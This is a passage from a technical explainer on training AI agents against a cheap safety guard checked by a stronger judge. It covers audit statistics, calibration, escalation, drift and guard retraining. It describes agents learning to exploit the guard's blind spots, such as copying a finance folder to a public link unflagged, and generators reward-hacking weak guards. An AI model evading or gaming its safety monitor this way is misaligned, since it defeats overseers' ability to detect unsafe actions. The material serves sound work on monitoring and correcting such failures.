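$$\hat{q}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in\text{audit}}(y_j-g_j).$$

The first term is the guard's average over all the actions, and the second is the average difference between judge and guard on the audited ones. This is the earlier correction for mean bias, with fresh labels at each update. Statisticians call the general method *prediction-powered inference*. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proves that its confidence intervals are valid no matter how inaccurate the predictions are. However, the guard must not have been trained on the audited labels, because its errors on them would then be unusually small.

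The estimate's variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{y-g}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_g}{N},$$

where $\sigma^2_{y-g}$ is the variance of the difference between judge and guard, and $\sigma^2_g$ is the variance of the guard's scores. The formula assumes that the audited actions are separate from the $N$ others, but the overlap makes little difference here. Averaging the audited labels and ignoring the guard gives a variance of $\sigma^2_y/n$. The guard therefore helps when its disagreements with the judge vary less than the labels themselves.

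### When the guard makes the estimate worse

As with the earlier sample of 2,000 labels, a guard that flags too much makes the estimate worse. Take 400 audits, a true rate of 1%, and a guard that outputs flags with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The guard misses 0.1% of all actions and wrongly flags 4.95%, so it disagrees with the judge on 5.05%. The variance of the difference is $0.0505-0.0485^2=0.048$, and the standard error of the corrected estimate is

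$$\sqrt{\frac{0.048}{400}+\frac{0.055}{15{,}360}}\approx 0.011.$$

This is larger than the 1% rate the trainer wants to measure. An estimate from the labels alone has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.0099/400}\approx0.005$, less than half as large.

On average, 400 audits contain four unsafe actions but about twenty disagreements. The number of unsafe actions typically varies by about two from sample to sample, while the number of disagreements varies by about 4.5. By correcting the guard's average, the trainer therefore replaces a small noisy count with a larger one that varies more.

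Calibrated probabilities don't have this fault. The variance of the difference can be written, as in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), as

$$\sigma^2_{y-g}=\sigma^2_y+\sigma^2_g-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,g).$$

If the guard is calibrated, the covariance equals $\sigma^2_g$, so the variance of the difference is $\sigma^2_y-\sigma^2_g$. The total variance is then no higher than with the judge's labels alone, as long as the guard scores at least as many actions as the judge audits.

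Calibrating the guard with too many false flags gives each flagged action a score of 0.154, the share of flags that are correct, and each unflagged action a score of 0.001. A false flag in the audit then shifts the sum by 0.154 instead of 1. The table gives the standard errors for 400 audits, including for a guard with far fewer false flags.

| Estimate of the true rate | Standard error, 5% false positives | Standard error, 0.1% false positives |
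|---|---|---|
| Audited labels alone | 0.50 points | 0.50 points |
| Correcting raw flags | 1.11 points | 0.24 points |
| Correcting calibrated scores | 0.46 points | 0.23 points |

Calibration prevents the loss but can't make a poor guard's scores informative. The calibrated scores help as much as about 60 extra labels when the guard has 5% false positives, and nearly 1,500 when it has 0.1%.

The tuned weight mentioned earlier, which multiplies the guard's scores in both terms of the estimate, also prevents the loss. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even with a biased guard. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives the best weight as

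$$w^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,g)}{(1+n/N)\,\sigma^2_g}.$$

For the guard with 5% false positives, this weight is 0.15, which gives the same standard error as calibrating the flags. But each audit has only about four unsafe actions, so the trainer would have to estimate the covariance from very few examples. Fixing the weight from earlier labels is safer.

Han recommends using the same few hundred labels to fit the isotonic map and measure the raw scorer's mean bias. Those labels can't also be used to test the map, because it is fitted to match their average exactly, so new audits are needed to check whether the corrected scores are still right.

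### Using audits and escalation together

Escalated actions can't replace the audit, because the guard's scores determined which ones the judge labelled. But they can make the audit more precise. The trainer replaces the guard's score with the judge's verdict on every escalated action, then applies the audit formula to the combined scores. The difference between score and verdict is zero for every escalated action, so only the guard's errors on the other actions add noise.

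If the guard with 5% false positives escalates every action it flags and scores the rest as zero, auditing 400 actions gives a standard error of 0.18 points. The judge would already have labeled about 23 of the audited actions, so it would label about 1,276 actions per update, or 8.3% of the total. If the judge instead labeled the same number of actions chosen at random, without using the guard, the standard error would be 0.28 points.

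A single audit is still too small for a tight budget. An error of 0.18 percentage points per action is about 0.05 unsafe actions per 30-action episode, a third of a budget of 0.15. Two thirds of audits would also contain none of the guard's misses, so the correction would usually be zero and occasionally large. Averaging audits over ten updates cuts the error by a factor of about three, but the multiplier then responds more slowly when the policy changes.

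The audit corrects the multiplier rule but barely changes the policy update, because most of the actions the guard missed keep their low costs. The trainer could multiply the correction on each audited action by $N/n$, which is 38.4 here, so that each action's expected cost equals the judge's label. But a single audited miss would then have a cost of about 38, and GRPO would still distort the result when it divides by the group's spread. Retraining the guard is a more practical way to penalize the behaviour consistently.

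The audit also can't find mistakes that the judge and guard share, so people need to check some of the audited actions too. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, JEV reported 100% confidence on 2,332 items, and JEV and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong on all but two of them.

### Late verdicts and mixed scores

Escalating only some actions can shorten the total wait far more than it shortens the slowest responses. If each action needs approval before it runs, a 30-step episode that escalates 5% of its steps waits about 7 seconds in total at the median response times for JEV and GPT-6, instead of 57 with GPT-6 alone. But when *JEV-as-a-Judge* ran its first threshold live on 510 pairs, the slowest 5% still took at least 4.26 seconds, compared with 4.49 for GPT-6 alone, because an escalated pair waits for both models.

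When nothing needs blocking, the 768 verdicts for an update could arrive in about six seconds with 256 requests open at once. A slower judge might not finish in time. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its reasoning-based safety model should assess, and sometimes runs that model separately from the main system to avoid delays. In training, the multiplier rule can include a late verdict in a later average. Using the verdict in a later policy update is harder, because it belongs to an episode from an older version of the policy. Dropping late verdicts would bias an audit if the judge took longest on long or difficult histories.

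If training goes ahead without the missing verdicts, some attempts have judge scores and others have guard scores. GRPO can then treat a difference between scorers as a difference between actions. Suppose all eight attempts at the invoice task send the accountant the same harmless email in slightly different words, and the rule sends actions that score above 0.3 to the judge. The guard scores five emails at 0.29, and they keep that cost. It scores the other three at 0.31, and the judge changes their cost to 0. If no other action has a cost, the standardised costs are +0.77 for the five attempts and −1.29 for the three. Training then favours the three wordings that the guard scored as slightly more suspicious.

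This can happen even when every verdict arrives on time. If the guard is calibrated, the judge would find about 30% of such borderline emails unsafe, so neither scorer would be harsher on average. Replacing the guard's scores near 0.3 with the judge's zeros and ones would still add noise.

Judging the whole group whenever one of its actions needs escalation would put all the attempts on the same scale, but it would take much more compute. A group contains 240 actions, so if escalations were independent, almost every group would go to the judge at a 5% escalation rate, and about one in five would at 0.1%. Judging only the matching step in each attempt would take less compute, but it works only when the attempts follow similar paths. The trainer could also reduce the jump by combining the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues do this for escalated exchanges, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's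 logit and 0.45 on the classifier's.

Comparing responses in pairs also avoids the problem, because one scorer decides each pair and being harsher on both responses doesn't change which one wins. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model with a fast reward model and sent pairs with uncertain reward scores to a language-model judge. Choosing pairs by uncertainty worked much better on reward-model benchmarks than choosing them at random with the same number of judge calls, and it improved the trained model. However, the experiments concerned the quality of chat responses, and pairwise comparisons don't provide the average cost needed for a safety budget.

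## What happens when the agent's behaviour shifts during training

A guard learns from synthetic actions or from actions produced by an early version of the policy. Training then changes the policy, so the actions the guard scores resemble its training examples less and less. This *drift* has two causes.

One reason the agent's behaviour shifts is that it uses new tools and encounters new situations as it gets better at its tasks. Suppose an office agent used to give up on password-protected invoices. Once it learns to look for the password in another folder, it reads files and calls tools that weren't in the guard's training data. The guard may then flag harmless actions or pass unsafe ones.

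Training favours unsafe actions that the guard wrongly passes, such as copying a finance folder to a public link to finish a task faster. The agent also learns to take fewer of the harmless actions that the guard wrongly flags, because they are penalised. The guard's false-positive rate can therefore fall during training while its recall gets worse.

A few unfamiliar choices can affect much of an episode. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks of 50 to 200 steps on graphical interfaces that keep changing. It also cites a known result that when a policy imitates demonstrations with an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step, its total loss over $H$ steps can grow as fast as $\epsilon H^2$, because each error can lead to situations that the demonstrations don't cover. A guard that reads the history has a similar problem. If the policy makes an unfamiliar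 choice at 2% of its steps, about 26% of the guard's inputs over 30-step episodes contain at least one such choice.

### How the guard's figures can hide the change

A trainer can detect the use of new tools by counting tool calls. Unsafe actions that the guard passes are harder to detect, because the guard's average score may not change. For example, the policy might learn to copy folders to public links, which the guard with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate never flags. If this doubles the true rate of unsafe actions, the guard's recall falls to 45%.

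| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of unsafe actions | 1% | 2% |
| Recall | 90% | 45% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Unsafe actions caught per update | 138 | 138 |
| Unsafe actions missed per update | 15 | 169 |
| Rate the guard reports | 5.85% | 5.80% |
| Rate after the error-rate correction | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The correction fails because it still uses the old recall. The multiplier rule therefore gets almost the same input as before, and the policy is not penalized for the copying.

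A random audit would reveal the change. In 400 audited actions, the average number of unsafe actions that the judge finds and the guard missed would rise from 0.4 before the change to 4.4 after it. The total number of unsafe actions would only rise from four to eight, which chance could more easily produce. Counting the guard's misses is therefore a faster test than estimating the overall rate of unsafe actions.

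### Training a model directly against a guard

Lee and colleagues tested how well guards work as a source of reward, using the guard they distilled in *HarmAug* and two older ones. They trained a language model to write prompts that draw harmful responses from a target model, which helps find weaknesses before release. The guard scored the target's responses to each prompt, and the reward combined this score with how natural the text was. The prompt-writing model learned to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward.

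After training, each generator wrote 1,024 prompts. Llama-Guard-3, the large teacher, then scored five responses to each prompt. Lee and colleagues also trained a generator on the teacher's own scores for comparison.

| Guard used as the reward | Score in training | Score when checked | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3 | n/a | 0.99 | 17h 23m |
| RoBERTa-R4 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 12h 19m |
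| HateBERT | 0.84 | 0.00 | 8h 32m |
| *HarmAug* guard | 0.83 | 0.82 | 9h 8m |

The three small guards gave nearly identical scores in training, but two of the generators had learned to write prompts that only their own guard scored as harmful. The distilled guard cut training time by 47%. The generator trained on it wrote more varied prompts than the one trained on the teacher, but its checked score was 0.17 lower.

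A test on fixed data would already have ruled out the two failed guards. On HarmBench, which tests the detection of harmful replies, RoBERTa-R4 had an F1 of 0.03 and HateBERT 0.14, compared with 0.83 for the distilled guard. The experiment is strong evidence that you can't identify a bad guard from the score during training, but only weak evidence that training can break a guard with good test scores. The check also favoured the distilled guard, because the checking model had labelled some of that guard's training data.

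Training pushes a constrained agent, such as the office agent, towards low harm scores, so the agent would exploit false negatives, such as the public link, whereas the prompt generator was trained towards high scores and exploited false positives, meaning harmless text that the guard scored as harmful. A guard can be robust to one kind of exploitation but not the other. For example, a guard that flags every mention of bank details would give a prompt generator plenty of false positives to exploit, but would still catch an agent that emails the bank sheet.

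The pressure also differs in strength. A higher harm score always helped the generator, whereas a lower cost helps the agent only while the multiplier is above zero. The agent's task reward, however, favours any unsafe shortcut that the guard passes, whatever the multiplier is.

A trainer could run the same experiment on agents by training a policy against each candidate guard on tasks with planted attacks, then having the judge label the trained policy's actions. If the guard flagged 0.5% of actions as unsafe and the judge flagged 5%, the guard would have failed in the same way as RoBERTa-R4 and HateBERT, with the sign reversed.

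### Overoptimisation

Researchers call it *overoptimisation* when a learned score keeps improving but the quality it stands for gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's labels, much as a guard is trained on a judge's, and then trained policies against the proxy. They compared the gold score with the KL divergence from the starting policy, a measure of how far the policy has moved.

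The gold score rose at first and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve for reinforcement learning as

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The curve returns to its starting value at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, for example, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 7.4 and has lost all its gains by 55.

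Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. The size of the policy had little effect on the amount of overoptimisation or on the distance at which the gold score peaked. However, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, they found no explicit law for the amount of training data. A trainer therefore can't use their results to work out how many judge labels a guard needs.

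The 2024 paper found the same pattern in methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The curve fitted the policies' GPT-4-judged win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

For a safety cost, the curve would be inverted. The true rate of unsafe actions would fall at first and then rise, while the guard's average stayed low. These studies concern rewards for whole responses, so a trainer can't use their constants to predict when an agent would reach the turning point, but can still look for one by plotting the rate of unsafe actions the judge finds in audits against how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

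### A reward that stayed accurate

Overoptimisation doesn't appear in every run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems using a 26-billion-parameter judge. The judge gave the probability that each final answer was correct, without access to the reference answer. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and then froze it.

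During training, the researchers checked every answer against the reference, only to measure accuracy. Over 100 steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. The trained model's score on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached when the reference answers supplied the reward. Its answers grew about 25% longer with both kinds of reward, so the added length was probably not a sign of exploitation.

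The judge's calibration was worse on hard problems. In a 50-step run on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge gave an average probability of 0.28 when the true accuracy was 0.17. The policy didn't seem to be exploiting the judge, because the share of wrong answers that the judge passed stayed at 9% to 10% throughout. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the error to calibration data that had a more ordinary mix of difficulty.

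A safety guard can have the same problem when training succeeds. Suppose unsafe actions make up 4% of the calibration data, and 20% of the actions scored 0.2 are unsafe. If training then lowers the policy's rate of unsafe actions to 1%, and the guard's scores for safe and unsafe actions are distributed as before, only about 6% of the actions scored 0.2 are unsafe. The guard's scores are now too high, although they still rank actions in the same order. The bias of Han's scorer on harmful responses also shifted as the policy learned.

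The run with the accurate reward was also short, at 25,600 answers. A trick that the policy produces once in 100,000 attempts has a 23% chance of appearing in a run of that length, but a 92% chance in the invented run's 256,000 episodes. Once the trick appears and earns a high reward, GRPO can make it more common. The experiment used a single random seed, and its judge was about 15 times as large as the policy, whereas a distilled guard may be smaller than the agent it scores. Mathematics may also be a favourable case, since solving the problem is one of the easiest ways to get a high score.

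### Labelling current actions and retraining

The most dependable way to fix an outdated guard is to have the judge label some of the policy's current actions and then train the guard on the labelled actions. This can correct both causes of drift, as long as the judge labels the unsafe actions correctly.

Lee and colleagues tried a similar update on CipherChat, an attack that hides harmful requests and replies in ASCII codes. At first, neither the distilled guard nor its teacher could detect it (both had an AUPRC below 0.5). Lee and colleagues then trained both for 200 steps, using old and new examples in every step to preserve what the guards had already learned. The distilled guard's AUPRC rose above 0.9 on CipherChat and stayed above 0.8 on the old data. Its training took half as long as the teacher's, and the teacher still had trouble detecting the attack afterwards.

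The new dataset had only 25 pairs of requests and replies, so the test provides little evidence about variants of the attack. The labels also came with the dataset. If the teacher had supplied them, many would have been wrong, and the student would have learned to keep missing the attack.

Finding enough examples can be difficult. If the copying makes up 0.1% of actions, a random sample of 4,000 labelled actions would contain about four cases. Once an audit finds a case, the trainer can focus labelling on the tool involved. If 20% of the agent's calls to the sharing tool create a public link that exposes private files, 200 labelled calls would contain about 40 cases.

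These targeted labels overstate how common the copying is, so the trainer should calibrate the guard on labels from randomly sampled actions, or weight the targeted labels to match the copying's true frequency.

### Reweighting the old labels

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) updates the reward model without new labels by retraining it on the original data, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to produce.

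A reward model of limited size can't match human preferences on every response. Even with unlimited data from the starting policy, it learns the best fit for that policy's responses, which may be a poor fit for responses later in training. A small guard has the same limitation.

Their labels are comparisons between two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$. If $\pi_0$ is the policy that wrote the responses, $\pi$ the current policy and $\ell$ the usual loss on one comparison, the reweighted loss is

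$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\,\ell],\qquad w=\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}.$$

A comparison between two responses counts more if the current policy is more likely than the old one to write both. On average, this weighting makes the old data represent the current policy.

For an agent, the guard's input includes the whole history, so the weight for action $t$ has to include every earlier action:

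$$w_t=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid h_k)}{\pi_0(a_k\mid h_k)}.$$

The probabilities of the tool outputs cancel because the environment responds to both policies in the same way. But the product of many ratios can become very large or small. If the current policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 30 actions, the weight is about 17. If it is 10% less likely each time, the weight is about 0.04, so a label in the first case counts over 400 times as much as one in the second.

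Most of the training signal then comes from a few labels. Suppose the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then 10,000 weighted labels would carry about as much information as 670 equally weighted ones at step 30, and only 45 at step 60.

Ackermann and colleagues control this by raising the weights to a small power (0.001 in their main language-model experiments). At that power, a weight of one million becomes 1.014. This keeps training stable, but it makes the weights so similar that the correction can have only a small effect.

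Training with PPO, an older alternative to GRPO, did improve their policies. The table shows how often a gold reward model rated the trained policy's summaries above reference summaries.

| Reward model during training | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 62.9% | 80.5% |
| Retrained on new responses with synthetic labels | 57.1% | 72.8% |
| Reweighted and retrained once | 71.4% | 87.7% |
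| Reweighted and retrained twice | 73.6% | 89.6% |

Much of this gain may have come from another change. PPO normally penalizes distance from the starting policy, but Ackermann and colleagues replaced that reference point with the latest policy each time they retrained the reward model. In a separate single-seed test, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding one reweighted retraining raised it to 68.6%, and a second raised it to 71.7%.

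Reweighting also can't teach the guard about actions missing from the old data. If the labelled episodes contain no public links, there are no examples of them to give more weight to. The method therefore suits small shifts towards actions that the judge has already labelled, and it works better for single responses than for long episodes.

### Updating the guard on its own scores

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model and the policy together, without outside labels. Its method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the average score for each prompt. At each step, the policy writes several responses, and SAVE compares their scores with this prediction. It drops responses that score close to the prediction, then trains the reward model to raise the scores above it and lower the scores below it. The policy then trains on the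 updated scores.

With a 4-billion-parameter policy, this raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. A new policy trained with the improved reward model won 33.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult instructions, up from 30.2%. Further training on the old preference data raised the reward model's average only to 76.4%.

Small changes to the method made it much less reliable. When Wang and colleagues used the group's average score instead of the learned prediction, accuracy fell to about 69%. Training on only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group gave almost no improvement. They explain that this training widens the gap even between two equally good responses, so the reward model learns superficial differences.

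For a safety guard, the bigger problem is that SAVE treats the model's own scores as evidence. If the guard scores the public link at 0.01, training on that score would make it even more confident that copying is safe. SAVE also learns which responses to a prompt are better than others, whereas a budget needs an absolute rate. Wang and colleagues call for human studies of safety-critical instructions. Updating on current responses, as SAVE does, could still work for a guard if the judge supplied the labels.

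Ackermann and colleagues' results with synthetic labels are a similar warning. When the labels didn't come from an outside source, retraining on current responses lowered the win rate for both models. On a chatbot task, retraining helped one model and hurt the other.

### Keeping the policy close to its start

Instead of changing the guard, a trainer can limit how far the policy moves. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward,

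$$R'=R-\kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\kappa$ sets its strength. This keeps most of the policy's actions similar to those the guard has learned to score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, though, the penalty gave no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given distance. Ackermann and colleagues could improve PPO by tuning the penalty, but it still did worse than their full method.

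One reason to doubt this protection for agents is that a rare unsafe action can become common without changing the policy much. Suppose the chance of copying the finance folder at one decision rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20, while the relative chances of the other actions stay the same. The divergence at that decision is 0.26, so the penalty is about 0.005 at the strength Han used, 0.02. If copying raises the agent's chance of success by 20 percentage points, the policy gains 0.01 in expected reward, about twice the penalty.

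A stronger penalty would discourage the copying but also slow the learning of useful skills. The penalty is better at preventing sudden, broad changes than at stopping a specific shortcut, though it can give the trainer more time to find the shortcut in an audit.

### Whether to freeze the guard

A frozen guard makes a run easier to interpret because the same action always gets the same score, so a change in the average score comes from the policy. Another team can reproduce the result, and the budget has the same meaning in every run. For a short run with familiar tools, these advantages may matter more than the small gain in accuracy from retraining.

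In a longer run, the guard's errors on new actions can build up, and if the guard stays fixed, the policy can keep exploiting the same misses. Retraining the guard removes some of these misses but also changes the cost it assigns to the same behaviour. If a retrained guard's false-positive rate rises from 5% to 6%, the average cost of a 30-action episode rises by about 0.3 even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. At Han's step size of 0.5, this adds about 0.15 to the multiplier at every update.

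Before switching to a new guard, the trainer can score the same recent actions with both guards and calibrate the new one on judge labels. If the multiplier rule uses a running average, the trainer should recompute that average with the new guard's scores. The same version of the guard must score every attempt in a GRPO group.

It is harder to notice when the guard forgets unsafe behaviour it used to recognise. Once penalties have taught the office agent to stop emailing the bank sheet, its current episodes contain few such leaks. A guard retrained only on those episodes could forget how to recognise them, and the agent could then start leaking by email again. The trainer should keep old unsafe examples in every round of retraining and test each new version of the guard on a fixed set that includes them.

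Retraining more often isn't necessarily better. Ackermann and colleagues got better results when they updated the reward model every 100,000 samples than every 50,000 or 25,000. They suspect this is because they reset PPO's second network at each change, and it needs time to become accurate again. GRPO doesn't use that network, so shorter intervals may suit it better. In the invented run, 100,000 episodes would be about 195 updates.

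### A worked refresh schedule

Before training, the judge labels 76,800 actions (1% of the run), which costs about $940 at GPT-6's price for short items. The trainer also sets aside a fixed test set with at least 500 unsafe actions, including synthetic ones if necessary, and never trains on it.

At every update, the judge labels 400 randomly chosen actions. The trainer tests the guard against these labels before adding any of them to the guard's training data. The table gives guidance on when to retrain a guard that starts with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate.

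| Measure | When to retrain |
|---|---|
| Unsafe actions that the guard missed in one audit | Three or more, confirmed by a second audit |
| Recall over the last ten audits | Below 75% |
| False-positive rate over the last ten audits | More than 1 percentage point from its starting value |
| Share of calls to tools that were rare in the guard's training data | Above 5% |
| Updates since the last retraining | 100 |

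If the guard hasn't changed and 1% of actions are unsafe, about 0.8% of audits will find three or more misses by chance, which is about four false alarms in 500 updates. The confirming audit prevents most of these. After the hidden change described earlier, a single audit would find three or more misses 81% of the time.

The ten-audit measures respond more slowly but detect smaller changes. If 1% of actions are unsafe, ten audits contain about 40 of them, so a recall of 90% has a standard error of nearly 5 points. A fall below 75% is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. As the policy gets safer, the trainer will need more audits for the same precision.

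The trainer should also track task success, the multiplier, and the guard's average score. If task success rises suddenly while the guard's average score stays flat, the agent may have found an unsafe shortcut. The judge should then label extra actions from the tasks that improved most.

When one of the measures calls for retraining, the trainer stops policy updates and follows these steps:

1. Have the judge label 4,000 more actions, half of them random and half from the tools and tasks where the guard failed. This costs about $49.
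2. Train the guard on equal parts old and new data, setting aside some of the new random labels.
3. Test it on the fixed set and on the new labels that were set aside. Reject it if recall on the fixed set falls by more than 3 points.
4. Calibrate it on other random labels, rescore the last ten updates and recompute the running average.
5. Resume training with the new guard scoring every attempt.

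If the audits show that the true rate has already passed the budget, the trainer should also return to a policy saved before the misses began to rise. Otherwise, training has to remove the shortcut from the current policy, and GRPO has no safe attempt to reinforce in any group where every attempt uses the shortcut.

With only the four routine retrainings, the labels for the whole run cost about $3,600, including $2,400 for audits. That is roughly 4% of the cost of having GPT-6 judge every action. Long histories would raise both figures, and each extra retraining would add about $49.

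After the last update, another 10,000 random labels would cost about $122 and estimate a 1% rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. People or a different judge should label part of this sample to catch mistakes that the guard and the original judge share.
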